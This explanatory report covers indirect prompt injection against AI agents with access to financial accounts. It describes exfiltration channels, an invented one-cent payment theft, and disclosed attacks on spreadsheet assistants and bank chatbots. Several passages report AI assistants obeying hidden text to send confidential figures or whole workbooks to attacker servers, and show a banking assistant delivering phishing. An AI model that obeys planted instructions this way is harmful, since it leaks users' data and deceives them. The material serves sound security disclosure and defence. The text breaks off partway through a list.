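# How AI agents with logged-in access can be made to send financial data to attackers

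## Agents, logged-in sessions and the routes by which data leaves

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools such as a browser, a mail account or a spreadsheet. People connect agents to their bank accounts, accounting software and inboxes so that the agent can fetch figures and write them up. An attacker can exploit that access to steal data without ever learning a password. The attacker writes instructions into something the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or the reference line of a payment, and the agent follows them as if the user had given them. It looks up a balance or a statement and sends it to the attacker endpoint, which is the server, form, inbox or account where the attacker collects the data. Security researchers call planting such instructions indirect prompt injection, and they call the transfer of data to someone not entitled to it exfiltration.

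When an attacker makes an agent send out a user's financial data, every step uses access the user granted, so the usual protections of an online account do little to stop it.

### What a login leaves behind

After a customer logs in, a bank's website issues a secret that the customer's software sends with each later request, so the customer doesn't have to enter the password again each time. *Session Management*, part of the digital identity guidelines from the US standards agency NIST, says that a session continues on the basis of possession of this secret. In a browser, the secret is usually stored in a cookie, a short string that the browser keeps for a particular site. The string can be meaningless in itself, because the server keeps its own record of which customer it belongs to. The authenticated session is the period after login in which the service accepts requests as the user's because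 they carry the secret. It ends when the user logs out or a time limit expires.

Browsers attach cookies to requests automatically, no matter who caused the request. Barth (2011), in *HTTP State Management Mechanism*, the internet standard for cookies, calls this "ambient authority". The address in a request identifies what is requested and the cookie supplies the permission, so anyone who chooses the address can use the logged-in user's permission. Barth was concerned with hostile websites, which could make a visitor's browser send requests to a site where the visitor was logged in.

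Applications that fetch a user's data from another service generally use an access token. In the older practice, the user gave the application their password, which gave it access to everything in the account. The user could shut out one application only by changing the password for all of them. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) set out a replacement in which the user logs in at a server that the service trusts and approves the request. That server then issues the application a token with a stated scope and lifetime. In Hardt's example, a printing company can fetch a customer's photos without having her password. NIST warns that a token can stay valid long after the user has left, and forbids services to treat a token alone as a sign that the user is present.

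### How an agent comes to act under the login

Some agents work in the user's own browser. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers one as a Chrome extension. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, published in August 2026, it reads pages, clicks links and fills out forms "using your existing logins". The security firm Trail of Bits tested several browsers with built-in agents and reported in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* that they automatically reuse the user's cookies for the agent's requests. A bank therefore receives the same cookie with the agent's request as it would with the customer's own click. OpenAI's Atlas browser, which the company was retiring in August 2026, had a mode in which the agent had no existing cookies to use and so, OpenAI explained, was not logged in to any of the user's accounts.

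The browser can also run on someone else's computer. ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's product for longer tasks, has a cloud browser that has been able to sign in to websites since 25 August 2026. The user types the password into a form, and OpenAI says the model never sees it. But the session persists on a machine at OpenAI, as Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* points out. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* describes how the agent works apart from the open tabs, cookies and stored passwords on the user's own computer. A misled agent can therefore reach fewer accounts. Hiding the password does little to protect the accounts that the user did sign in to in the cloud browser, since the session no longer needs it.

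Delegated tokens give an agent access without a browser. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) describe a plugin for business data whose queries run with the "existing permissions" of the account the user connects. If an employee can open every budget in the company, the agent can too by default.

Finally, a bank or a software company may build the assistant into its own product. The customer logs in as usual, and the assistant works on the records that the login opened. Customers do not grant it access separately, and many probably do not think they have granted it access at all.

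### Why the model follows planted text

Databases once had a similar weakness. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field on a web page, and the database runs it. Engineers largely solved this with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the visitor's input separately, so the database never runs the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that language models have no equivalent. A model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from a single sequence that contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever web page or email the agent has just opened. Developers can mark off the outside text or train the model to give it less weight, but the model still has no built-in separation between instructions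 and data.

The attacker needs no contact with the model or the user. Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues (2026) observe in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* that controlling a single page, document or search result that the agent is likely to open may be enough. The user is the victim of an indirect prompt injection, unlike in jailbreaking, where someone uses prompts to get a model to produce material that its maker forbids.

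Instructions that an attacker has put in a web page now usually fail against the best models. In June 2025, the software developer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, wrote that an agent asked to summarise a page containing such instructions would very probably carry them out. Anthropic has since measured the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, using attacks written by professional testers. Among attacks that reached the model, 17.6% succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against the newer Opus 5, before any additional safeguards. With Anthropic's full set of safeguards switched on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against another model, Fable 5.

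These are large improvements, but training a model only makes attacks rarer, whereas a parameterised query rules an attack out. David C notes that attackers have endless ways to rephrase an instruction. A success rate of 0.3% may be tolerable for one user over a short period, but it is less reassuring when an attacker can send the same text to a million inboxes.

David C prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate authority and can be tricked into using it for someone who lacks it. The standard example comes from a commercial computer system of the 1970s. A compiler had permission to write to the directory where it kept usage statistics, which also held the company's billing records. A user who had no permission to change the billing file asked the compiler to save some output and named that file as the destination.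 The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the output overwrote the billing records.

An agent with a bank session is in the same position as the compiler. But David C stresses that engineers could fix the compiler by making it specify whose authority it was using for each file. Nobody knows how to make a language model reliably separate the user's wishes from a stranger's text, so he advises designers to assume that it will sometimes fail and to limit the harm a failure can cause.

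### The three conditions

A confusable model cannot leak private data if it has no access to any or no way to send it out. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names the combination that exposes an agent to data theft: access to private data, exposure to text that an outsider can write, and a way to communicate externally that could carry the data. The last is the exit channel, meaning any action that takes data outside.

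Trail of Bits arrived at much the same scheme by tracing how data moves through a browser with an agent, and its tests show what happens when part of the combination is missing. Planted text alone could make the agent give false answers. When there was also an exit channel, the attackers could obtain the conversation between user and agent, which may or may not be sensitive. When the agent could also fetch pages from sites where the user was logged in, they could obtain private account data.

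Agents that handle financial data tend to meet all three conditions. An agent with access to an inbox can read statements and invoices, receive messages from anyone, and send mail. A bank account also contains outside text, because its transaction list includes text written by whoever paid the customer. Blocking outside text is therefore difficult in practice, and blocking access to private data defeats the purpose of the agent. Willison considers the exit channel generally the easiest of the three to remove, and companies have usually closed it when researchers reported a leak.

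### The exit channels

Any text that follows the site's name in a web address also reaches the server, and servers commonly log the addresses requested. An agent that can compose an address and request it can therefore write a message into that log. Several of the channels below require only this ability. They come from Trail of Bits' tests and from the cases collected in Willison (2026), *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"*.

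- Loading an image: the application fetches a picture from an address that contains the data.
- Opening a page: the agent visits an outside address that contains the data.
- Offering a link: the agent displays a link that contains the data, and the user's click sends it.
- Submitting a form: the agent enters the data in a form whose answers the attacker can read.
- Sending a message: the agent mails or posts the data to an account the attacker can read.
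- Uploading a file: the agent copies a document into storage that the attacker controls.
- Writing in a shared place: the agent puts the data in a comment or record that outsiders can open.
- Running a search: the query contains the data, and the attacker has a way to observe queries.

Images are especially risky because they can leak data without a click. When the application displays an agent's answer that includes an image, it requests the image and sends the data out with that request.

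Websites can defend against this with a content security policy, a list of the addresses their pages may contact. The site sends the list with the page, and the browser refuses to load images or other material from anywhere else. This is a type of allowlist, which means the system permits only the addresses or actions listed. Two cases in Willison's catalogue show how such a list can fail. The email application Superhuman allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms, which records data sent in a simple request for an address. Planted text in one email led Superhuman's assistant to send the contents of dozens of others, some of them financial, to the attacker's form. At Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, the list still included a domain whose registration had lapsed. Researchers at Noma Security registered the domain and received data about sales contacts.

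Both companies fixed the fault. Salesforce's was an oversight that an audit can catch. Superhuman's is harder to prevent, because a list of domains that allows the company's own form also allows a stranger's form on the same domain. The policy also covers only what a page loads in a browser, not requests that the agent sends from a server or addresses that it opens in a new tab.

### One theft, request by request

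In this invented example, Nadia uses an agent in her own browser, without the screening that some current products add. A few days earlier, a stranger who knew her account number paid her one cent and used the payment's reference line to write instructions for an agent. The bank accepted the payment because the account number and amount were valid and the reference was ordinary text.

1. Nadia logs in to her bank with a password and a code from her phone. The login check passes because she is the customer. The connection is encrypted and leads to the bank's genuine server. The bank sets a session cookie in her browser.
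2. She asks the agent for last month's transactions, and the agent opens the page. The browser attaches the cookie, so the login check passes. The permission check passes because the account is hers, and the encryption check passes as before.
3. The agent's software sends the text of the page to the model. Nadia's login with the AI company is valid, she has permission to use the service, and encryption protects the text on its way. None of these checks has anything to do with what a sentence means. The model takes the reference line of the one-cent payment as part of its task.
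4. The agent opens the account overview and reads the balance. Login, permission and encryption pass for the same reasons as in step 2. Nadia is free to look at her own balance, and the request carries her cookie.
5. The agent opens an address on an outside server, with the balance written into it. That server requires no login. The bank's permission check does not run, because the request never goes to the bank. The encryption check does run, and it passes: the attacker's server has a valid certificate for its own name.
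6. The agent gives Nadia a correct list of her transactions. No further request leaves the browser and no check runs. The attacker reads the balance in the server's log.

Encryption worked as intended at step 5, but it only keeps eavesdroppers from reading what passes between the two ends of a connection, and here the attacker was one of the ends. Nothing in the chain checked the request at step 5 against what Nadia had asked for. A content security policy on the bank's pages would not have blocked the request, because the agent went to a new address instead of loading something into the bank's page.

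The idea that an attacker could plant text in a payment reference to manipulate an AI assistant predates most agents. In August 2023, David C's *Exercise caution when building off LLMs* described a hypothetical bank assistant that a customer asks about her spending. The assistant reads a transaction containing the planted text, which causes it to send her money to the attacker.

### Neighbouring kinds of theft and error

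That scenario ends in a fraudulent payment, which is a different problem for a bank than data theft. The bank can require a confirmation, set a limit or impose a delay before a payment changes the account. Customers check their balances all the time, and doing so leaves the account unchanged.

Cookie theft is also different, because the thief copies the session cookie and uses it from another machine. NIST describes a remedy, sessions bound to a device, in which the browser must prove cryptographically that it holds the session's secret, so a copied cookie alone is useless. Nadia's browser would have passed that test, because the cookie never left her computer and every request to the bank came from the real session there. Malware is hostile code running on the victim's machine, which a scanner can look for, whereas the stranger's payment contained only text. Planted text and malware can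 be combined, since Trail of Bits found that many browsers with agents run weeks or months behind on security updates, and planted text could steer such a browser to a page that exploits an unpatched flaw.

An agent can also leak data without an attacker. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre warns that an assistant may expose sensitive information because someone tricks it or because it makes a mistake. It might, for example, attach the wrong spreadsheet to an email. An attacker chooses the data and its destination and can try again, whereas a mistake sends data to a more or less accidental recipient. Limiting where the agent may send data helps with both problems, but a filter that looks for planted instructions doesn't prevent mistakes.

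### What the data is worth when no money moves

A thief who knows someone's balance and recent transactions can phone them, pose as the bank's fraud department, and be believed because he can describe a recent purchase. The same details may answer the questions some companies ask to verify a customer's identity. The thief can also use balances to pick which victims are worth the effort and salary dates to decide when to call. Some payments reveal an illness, a debt or an affair, which the thief can use for blackmail.

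Leaked financial data can do more harm to a company. A list of suppliers with the dates and amounts of their invoices gives a fraudster most of what they need to send a convincing fake invoice. A financial model may contain unannounced earnings or the price the company would accept in a sale, and a trader or rival could profit from either without taking money from the company's accounts. A bank can sometimes recall a payment, but a company can't undo the leak of a forecast once a competitor has read it.

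## Spreadsheet assistants that sent financial models to an outside server

Companies do much of their financial planning in spreadsheets, and several software makers now offer assistants that read and edit them. *AI in Excel and Google Sheets*, a guide from the security firm PromptArmor, explains how text planted in an imported table can make such an assistant send confidential figures from the same workbook to an attacker. Between November 2025 and May 2026, the firm demonstrated such attacks on Anthropic's Claude for Excel, Sheets AI from the finance software company Ramp, and OpenAI's ChatGPT for Google Sheets.

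PromptArmor sells monitoring of the AI features in other companies' software, so it benefits from alarming findings. Its attacks were demonstrations, and it reported no theft from a real company. But the vendors' reactions support its account. Ramp told PromptArmor it had resolved the issue, Anthropic redesigned a warning, and OpenAI removed a capability from its assistant.

In March 2026 Microsoft patched a flaw in Excel that it rated critical. TrendAI ZDI's *The March 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) explains that an attacker could use the flaw to make Microsoft's Copilot agent send data out without a click from the user. Sophos' *March Patch Tuesday visits 15 product families* relays a similar description from Microsoft. Nobody was known to have exploited the flaw when the patch came out. Microsoft could correct it because it was a conventional programming error, of a type that lets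 an attacker's text run as code. The attacks on Ramp's and Anthropic's assistants did not need such an error because they used a spreadsheet function that was working as intended.

### Why a formula can send data out

A spreadsheet formula usually calculates something from other cells, but some formulas fetch data from the internet. Excel's IMAGE function displays a picture from a web address, and WEBSERVICE fetches data from an online service. Google Sheets has functions that import tables and feeds from websites. A shop can use these functions to show product photos beside its stock list, and a treasurer can use them to keep exchange rates current.

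A formula that requests a web address often has to include data from the workbook in that address. For example, a formula that looks up an exchange rate must include the currencies the user wants, and another formula could put a profit forecast in the same part of the address. Both formulas are valid, and an ordinary workbook doesn't mark which cells are secret.

After the assistant writes the formula, the spreadsheet program itself sends the request. Blocking the model's own web access therefore doesn't prevent this kind of leak if the model can still write formulas that make web requests.

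Spreadsheets have carried malware for decades, mostly in macros, which are small programs stored in the file. Software makers responded by blocking macros in files from the internet and restricting unsigned add-ins. PromptArmor points out that these controls don't apply to planted instructions, which are text in a cell. The dangerous formula appears only when the assistant writes it into the user's own workbook.

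Workbooks often contain text from outside sources. Analysts paste in market data, suppliers send templates, and some companies automatically turn incoming emails into rows. An export from a customer database can include free-text fields filled in by customers. Few people read every cell, and an attacker can match the planted text's colour to the background so that even a careful reader misses it.

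### Ramp Sheets AI

Ramp Sheets is a spreadsheet editor with a built-in assistant. Ramp (2025) describes it as the work of Ramp Labs, a group that runs AI experiments inside the company, and dates its launch to November 2025. The assistant could edit a workbook without asking the user first. PromptArmor's *Ramp's Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials* sets out an attack that took advantage of this:

1. The user opens a workbook that contains a confidential financial model, a set of linked calculations that project the company's results.
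2. She imports a table of industry growth statistics into a separate tab. It comes from outside the company, perhaps from a website, an email or a shared drive.
3. The table contains instructions in white text on a white background. She can't see them, but the assistant reads the contents of the cells whatever their colour.
4. She asks the assistant to compare her model with the industry statistics.
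5. The assistant reads the planted instructions along with the statistics and follows them. It collects figures from the financial model and writes an image formula, with the attacker's server as the address and the figures added to the end.
6. The assistant inserts the formula into the workbook without asking for approval. The formula triggers a request for the image, and the attacker reads the figures in the server's log.

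The user asked an ordinary question that required the assistant to read both the confidential model and the imported table, so tighter permissions on the workbook would not have helped much. Keeping the two in separate tabs made no difference either. Ramp could have blocked the picture from an unknown server without disrupting the task, because the comparison did not require it.

PromptArmor shows a successful run but gives no attack success rate.

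The firm reported the problem to Ramp's security address on 19 February 2026 and wrote again on 27 February and 13 March. Ramp confirmed receipt on 14 March and said the report had arrived while the company was moving between disclosure programmes. On 16 March, 25 days after the first report, Ramp wrote that the issue "was resolved earlier today at approximately noon eastern time".

In the reply PromptArmor quotes, Ramp doesn't say what it changed. It may have added an approval step, blocked images from unknown servers or made the model better at ignoring planted text. Blocking unknown servers would protect users best, because it would work even when the model followed the planted text.

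### Claude for Excel

Anthropic's assistant did ask before editing, but the attack still worked. The company had released Claude for Excel as a research preview in October 2025. The preview's help page, *Claude for Excel*, already told customers not to use the product with spreadsheets from untrusted sources. It said that Anthropic's own tests had found cases in which planted text could make Claude send out sensitive information through formulas. It also listed types of formula that users could approve or refuse, including IMAGE. The list put IMAGE under "file system access" instead of external data fetching, so a reader would not have learned from it that an image formula can contact a web server.

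PromptArmor documented the attack in *CellShock* on 18 November 2025. The set-up was almost the same as in the later Ramp case, with a confidential model and an imported table of growth statistics. This time the user asked for a visualisation and a summary comparing the model with the industry data. The planted text falsely presented the attacker's server as a charting service, so the malicious formula looked like a way to do what the user had asked.

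Claude then asked for permission with a prompt titled "Add visualization", which described the edit as setting a cell range. This was accurate, since the user had asked for a visualisation and inserting a formula does set a cell. But the prompt did not show the formula, so she could not see that the edit would contact an outside server or that the address contained her company's figures. She approved the edit, Excel requested the image, and the server logged revenue projections, cash flow growth and operating margins.

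Excel has its own warnings about workbooks that connect to outside services, but they did not appear. PromptArmor found that Excel omits them when the user created the workbook on her own computer or has marked the file or its folder as trusted. These exceptions make sense if the danger is a malicious file from elsewhere, but here the planted text was copied and pasted into the user's own file.

Looking at the workbook afterwards did not reliably reveal the leak either. The server returned a single white pixel as the picture. In some runs Claude checked the cell before the picture had loaded, mistook the blank cell for an error and put an ordinary chart over it. The user then had the chart she wanted, although the figures had already been sent to the outside server.

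A company that suspected a leak might have trouble reconstructing it. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Office Add-ins*, a 2026 analysis by another security vendor, found that exchanges between the add-ins and Anthropic do not appear in Microsoft's audit logs. Anthropic's current help page, *Use Claude for Excel*, says that Anthropic's enterprise audit logs omit them too. Enterprise customers can now send detailed records to their own monitoring systems, but customers on cheaper plans have no equivalent. Users can also have Claude log its actions in a separate tab.

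Anthropic changed the approval prompt within days of the November test. A red warning now appears before Claude inserts a formula that can cause outside network traffic. According to PromptArmor, the warning displays the full formula. A user who asked for a chart can see that the edit involves an unfamiliar web address, and she may recognise her own figures in the address.

PromptArmor tested the new version on 24 November and found two problems with the warning. It did not always appear, which led the firm to suspect that a language model was deciding when to show it. It also did not display every character a formula could contain, so a user could approve an address without seeing all of it. The firm has not said whether Anthropic later fixed these problems.

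Anthropic had meanwhile made a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, the default. PromptArmor judged it much more resistant to planted text, though not immune. Users could still choose the older Sonnet 4.5, and the original attack still worked on that model after the update. Anthropic's own measurements show that newer models have since improved further, so an attack using the same table would probably fail much more often today. An approval prompt matters most when the model has already followed the planted instructions.

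Anthropic still advises customers to use the product only with trusted spreadsheets and to avoid vendor files, downloaded templates and data imports. Yet on the same page it suggests asking Claude to map an imported data file to the company's standard format or to pull the line items out of an invoice. Much of the assistant's useful work involves outside material. An analyst can check where a table came from but can't tell from that whether somebody has tampered with it.

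### ChatGPT for Google Sheets

The formula attacks could send only what the AI model had put into the address, which in Claude's case was a summary of the financial model. The attack on ChatGPT for Google Sheets took whole workbooks, because the assistant could run scripts.

OpenAI released the ChatGPT extension for Google Sheets as a beta on 22 April 2026 and made it generally available on 5 May. Like Excel, Google Sheets can run small programs that automate work, which are written in Apps Script. PromptArmor's *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks* describes an attack that again starts with a financial model and an imported sheet containing hidden white text. The user asked ChatGPT to help integrate the new data into the financial model. The hidden text made ChatGPT run a script, controlled by the attacker, that sent the financial model to the attacker's server.

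The stolen model contained a link to a budgeting spreadsheet. The script found the link, copied that workbook too, and searched it for more links. It took 12 workbooks in all, although the user had asked about one and the planted text was in a single sheet. Finance teams routinely link their files to each other, so a script that follows links can collect a good part of a company's planning from one starting point.

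PromptArmor says the script could reach the linked workbooks because of the permissions the user had granted the extension. According to its 22 April listing on Google Workspace Marketplace, Google's add-on store, the extension requested permission to view and manage spreadsheets "that this application has been installed in". Most people would probably not take that to include every workbook linked from the one on screen. The wording doesn't make clear when an application counts as installed in a spreadsheet, and PromptArmor doesn't explain how the script's access to the linked workbooks fits with it.

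Users could switch off the extension's "Apply edits automatically" option to check each change, but the attack succeeded even with the option off. One possible reason is that the setting covered changes to the sheet, while the script read data and sent it elsewhere. A user who had switched the option off would reasonably have expected ChatGPT to ask before running a program that could read her files. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Excel and new financial data integrations* (2026) had encouraged that expectation for the Excel version. It says ChatGPT asks for permission before it changes a workbook so that users can review each step and undo edits, but undoing an edit would not recover data the script had already sent.

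PromptArmor also found that clicking the stop button in the ChatGPT sidebar did not halt a script that had already started. Once started, the script ran without further input from the model, and even a user who noticed something odd could not interrupt the theft from the sidebar.

The same kind of script could cover the ChatGPT sidebar with an imitation run by the attacker. The imitation could record everything the user typed, prompt them to reconnect other accounts, or show a fake login page to capture their OpenAI password. This would have given the attacker access that lasted beyond the spreadsheet session. The permissions in the extension's listing included displaying and running third-party web content inside Google's applications, which is broadly what such an overlay requires.

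Some readers of the report objected that the user's request, visible in a screenshot, told ChatGPT to follow the step-by-step workflow in the comparison sheet. This made the attack easier because ChatGPT had been told to expect instructions there, and it is fair to question how likely the attack was to succeed with other requests. But people do send each other spreadsheets with instructions in them, and a user who asks an assistant to follow a workflow for updating a financial model has not agreed to let it copy her other files.

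PromptArmor reported the attack to OpenAI on 8 May 2026, three days after the assistant's general release, and got an automated reply. It wrote again on 12 and 18 May, heard nothing more, and published on 25 May, seventeen days after its first report. Security researchers often wait ninety days. The firm justified publishing by citing OpenAI's silence and its documentation, which did not mention the assistant's ability to run scripts or the risk from planted text.

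After the report became public, a member of OpenAI's security team wrote that the company had overlooked it in its disclosure process and had since removed the model's ability to generate Apps Script code. He expected this to eliminate the risk to users of the extension. OpenAI was also reconsidering how it isolates such features and reviewing similar functions in its other products.

Removing the model's ability to write scripts is a stronger remedy than another prompt, because an attacker can then no longer trick the model into writing one. Users lose some automation. The reply did not mention formulas that fetch from the web, however, which removing scripts does not by itself prevent. After the fix, OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets* advised users to review formulas and changed cells before sharing or relying on the results. Such a review helps catch mistakes but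 may come too late to stop a leak, because a formula that fetches from the web can send data out as soon as the assistant inserts it. The page still did not mention prompt injection. Google Workspace Marketplace has since listed more than three million installations of the extension, up from about 185,000 when the attack became public.

### What an approval must show

An approval prompt protects users only if it shows them what they are agreeing to. If an action sends data out, the prompt needs to show that data will leave, where it will go and what it contains. The first prompt in Claude for Excel did not include any of this information.

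Displaying the full formula gives the user most of the missing information, but in a form that is easier for programmers to read than for accountants. The figures can be hard to spot among the symbols in a long address. If the formula refers to cells instead of containing their values, the user sees only a cell range and has to look up its contents. A clearer prompt would tell the user, for instance, that the edit will send next year's projected revenue to a particular website. The software can work this out from the finished address before it makes the request. It should not rely on the model to describe the edit, since a model that has followed planted text may repeat the attacker's explanation.

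For the same reason, a fixed rule should determine when the warning appears. A program can reliably check whether a formula contains a function that contacts the internet. If a language model controls the warning instead, as PromptArmor suspected in Anthropic's case, the warning can fail in the same way as the assistant it is meant to check.

It is harder to decide how often an assistant should ask for approval. PromptArmor criticises an assistant it calls GPT for Excel and Sheets for asking once per session, because one approval then covers many later edits that the user has never seen. But people who have to approve dozens of harmless edits stop reading the prompts, a problem that browser agents share. The list in Anthropic's help page includes INDIRECT, which financial modellers use to refer to other cells and which doesn't normally contact the internet. If its confirmations look much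 like those for a formula that does contact the internet, users will learn to click through both.

The prompt also has to cover every way data can leave the workbook, including those that don't involve cells. Claude for Excel can use connectors to the user's other services, such as Gmail and Slack. Pluto Security found that Anthropic's built-in instructions for Claude in Excel and PowerPoint said it could not send messages or connect to outside services, though the same request included the tools to do so. In a PowerPoint test, Claude declined to send a calendar invitation, then sent it after one follow-up question from the user. Anthropic told the researchers that the instructions were product guidance, not a security control. The test doesn't show that planted text would have had the same effect, because the follow-up came from a legitimate user, but it does mean that a company can't rely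 on those instructions to stop the assistant from using outside services.

Companies can also avoid relying on the user's judgement. PromptArmor recommends that administrators set organisation-wide restrictions on image formulas and other content that makes network requests, and keep untrusted data out of workbooks that contain sensitive figures. Restricting image formulas would have stopped the image request in the Claude attack even after the user clicked approve. It would also break the stock list with product photos, unless the administrator could permit particular servers by name.

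## Banks' own assistants attacked through payment references

An attacker can put text in a bank customer's transaction history by sending her a cent or two. Payments usually come with a reference, a short line in which the payer writes what the money is for. The attacker also needs the customer's account number, which many businesses print on their invoices. The customer doesn't have to do anything, whereas a spreadsheet assistant can read an attacker's table only after the user has imported it. If the bank's app has a built-in assistant, it may read the reference the next time the customer asks about her transactions.

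Banks can't simply delete references that look suspicious. For transfers in euros, the European Payments Council's *SEPA Credit Transfer Scheme Rulebook* (2024) allows up to 140 characters of free text, which every bank and clearing system involved, including the customer's own bank, must pass on "in full and without alteration". Companies use references to match incoming payments to invoices, often automatically, and a single changed character could break the match. But the duty concerns what the customer receives, so a bank could presumably show the customer the whole reference and still keep it out of the text it gives to a language model.

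In 2023, David C described an attack of this kind on a hypothetical bank assistant. In 2026, two security firms tried attacking real banks' assistants through payment references.

### A phishing message inside bunq's app

bunq is an online bank with more than 20 million customers, and its app includes an AI assistant that answers questions about their accounts. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe an attack that their security firm, Blue41, carried out on the assistant in a controlled test:

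1. The attacker transfers €0.02 to the customer and writes instructions for the assistant in the payment's description. The attacker does nothing further.
2. The customer opens the app and asks to see her recent transactions.
3. The assistant fetches the records, including the two-cent payment, and passes them to the language model so that it can answer her.
4. The model follows the planted instructions. Its reply tells the customer that she has to confirm her identity again, as if the bank required it.

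This is phishing, in which a fraudster poses as a trusted organisation to get someone to reveal a password or another secret. The demonstration produced a phishing message inside the bank's app but did not send any data out. The customer would have lost data only if she had acted on the message, for example by entering her login details on a page the attacker controlled. Vissers and Van hamme do not report that anyone did.

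A false message in the assistant's reply is still dangerous. Banks advise customers to ignore links in emails and open the app instead, but that doesn't help when the message is in the app. The reply can also mention real transactions. An ordinary fraudster has to obtain these details before writing a convincing message, but here the model can add them from the customer's records, so the attacker doesn't need to see them.

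Five weeks before Blue41 published its study, bunq's *Irish users trust bank-built AI nearly twice as much as generic chatbots* (2026) presented a survey in which people ranked fraud prevention as the most important thing AI could do for them in banking. This suggests that many customers would take a security warning from their bank's assistant seriously, although the survey promoted bunq's own assistant, Finn, and survey answers may not reliably predict what people will click on.

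Blue41 sells monitoring for AI agents, so it gains from showing that other defences fall short. Its study includes neither the attack's success rate nor the number of attempts the firm needed. But Blue41 named bunq when it published the result and describes working with the bank on the fix, although a later version of the study mentions only "a leading European bank".

### Why the filter missed the planted text

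bunq already had filters in place. Filters of this type read a piece of outside text and estimate whether it contains an attack. They work well on crude attempts: in an example Blue41 shows, a filter flagged an obvious planted instruction with high confidence. The text that misled bunq's assistant resembled ordinary transaction data and contained none of the familiar phrases that tell a model to disregard its instructions.

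Better training on such phrases would not fully solve this, because whether a payment reference is harmful depends partly on its context. A line asking the reader to confirm some details is normal when a supplier sends it to a bookkeeper, but it becomes a request from the bank if the bank's assistant repeats it in a reply. To detect the danger, a filter would need information about what the customer had asked, how the assistant would use the text and what the assistant could do.

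*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) examines the same difficulty using pairs of business emails that differ in a single clause. In one email of each pair, that clause claims an authorisation the user never gave. Two filters from Meta that saw only the emails did little better than chance at telling them apart. This is hardly surprising, because an attacker's false claim that the finance director has approved a request may be worded the same as a true and useful one. A mildly worded instruction can also escape detection without a false claim of authority. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that three filters detected almost nothing suspicious in one placed inside an ordinary document.

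For this reason, *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) argues for judging planted text together with the user's task and the system around it. A filter that also saw the customer's question might detect that listing transactions is no reason to ask for a login. But that filter would probably be a language model too, so an attacker could try to mislead it. Banks also have to consider false alarms, because people write all sorts of things in payment references. A customer won't rely on an assistant that leaves out her rent because the landlord worded the reference oddly.

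### What changed at bunq

Vissers and Van hamme discussed four remedies with bunq: giving the assistant fewer untrusted fields, separating data from instructions more clearly, restricting links to outside sites, and monitoring the assistant for unusual replies. The researchers and bunq then confirmed that the bank's measures had resolved the problem. Vissers and Van hamme do not report which of the four remedies bunq adopted.

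Withholding the reference would be the most dependable of these against an attack by payment, because the model can't follow text it never receives. When a customer asks for her recent transactions, the model may need to supply only names, dates and amounts, and the app can add the references itself. But without the reference, the model can't answer some questions, such as which customer has paid a particular invoice. Payers and merchants can also write in other fields. Vissers and Van hamme list merchant details, support messages and uploaded documents among the places where outside text can reach an assistant.

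Separating data from instructions helps less than it sounds, since the model may still follow instructions in text labelled as data. Restrictions on the reply are more reliable if ordinary software enforces them. The app could remove every link that doesn't lead to the bank's own site, but that would not stop a message asking the customer to phone a number. Blue41 also recommends that assistants not freely ask for credentials. A bank could go further by handling all logins through the app's normal login screen and telling customers that the chat will never ask them to log in.

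Blue41 sells monitoring intended to catch attacks that get past the other controls. It looks for changes in an assistant's behaviour, such as starting to add outside web addresses, leaving out information it would normally show, or consulting data sources it doesn't usually need. An alert may come too late for the first customer who sees the false message, but it can protect others if the attacker has sent them the same payment.

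### When a bank's website runs the assistant's reply

Planted text can do more damage if the bank's website treats the assistant's reply as code. Web pages are written in HTML, which uses tags to make the browser show a heading, load an image or run a program. If a website doesn't keep its developers' tags separate from tags in outside text, an attacker's code can run as though it were part of the site. This is called cross-site scripting (XSS).

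MDN's *Cross-site scripting (XSS)*, part of a reference work for web developers, gives two conditions for an XSS attack. The site accepts input that an attacker could have written, and it includes that input in a page without making sure the browser won't run it. The attacker's code can then read the site's pages and make requests with the user's credentials. The browser's same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading another's content, doesn't prevent this because the browser treats the attacker's code as the bank's own.

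The flaw is old and still very common. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranked it first, as did the 2024 list.

A researcher at the security firm Positive Security came across the flaw while using a new AI chatbot at the firm's own business bank. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (10 August 2026) does not name the bank. The researcher had opened the chatbot to find a transaction and, out of curiosity, asked it to add a payee whose name contained an HTML tag. The chatbot's reply included the tag, and the bank's page rendered it as HTML instead of displaying it as text. Within two minutes of starting to use the chatbot, the researcher had harmless test code running inside the bank's web application. Some safeguard blocked one well-known version of the test, but a less common version got through.

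At this stage the researcher could attack only their own account, because somebody had to type the code into the chat. A criminal would have had to persuade the victim to type it. Positive Security therefore looked for ways to get the code into another customer's conversation, and tried an invoice and a bank transfer.

Businesses often receive invoices as PDF files, and the bank's chatbot could take the payee's details from an uploaded PDF. The researchers made a PDF that contained the code and some instructions in white text on a white background, as PromptArmor had done in its spreadsheets. When a user uploaded the file and asked the chatbot to add the payee, the code ran in the user's session.

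The bank transfer was more difficult. Besides the limit of 140 characters, the payment rules forbid the brackets that enclose an HTML tag. On a conventional banking page, Positive Security considers it highly unlikely that anyone could deliver cross-site scripting through a payment reference. A language model, however, can rewrite what it reads, so the researchers used the model to restore what the payment system would not carry. The attack went as follows:

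1. The attacker sends the customer two payments of one cent each. Their references together contain a disguised piece of web code.
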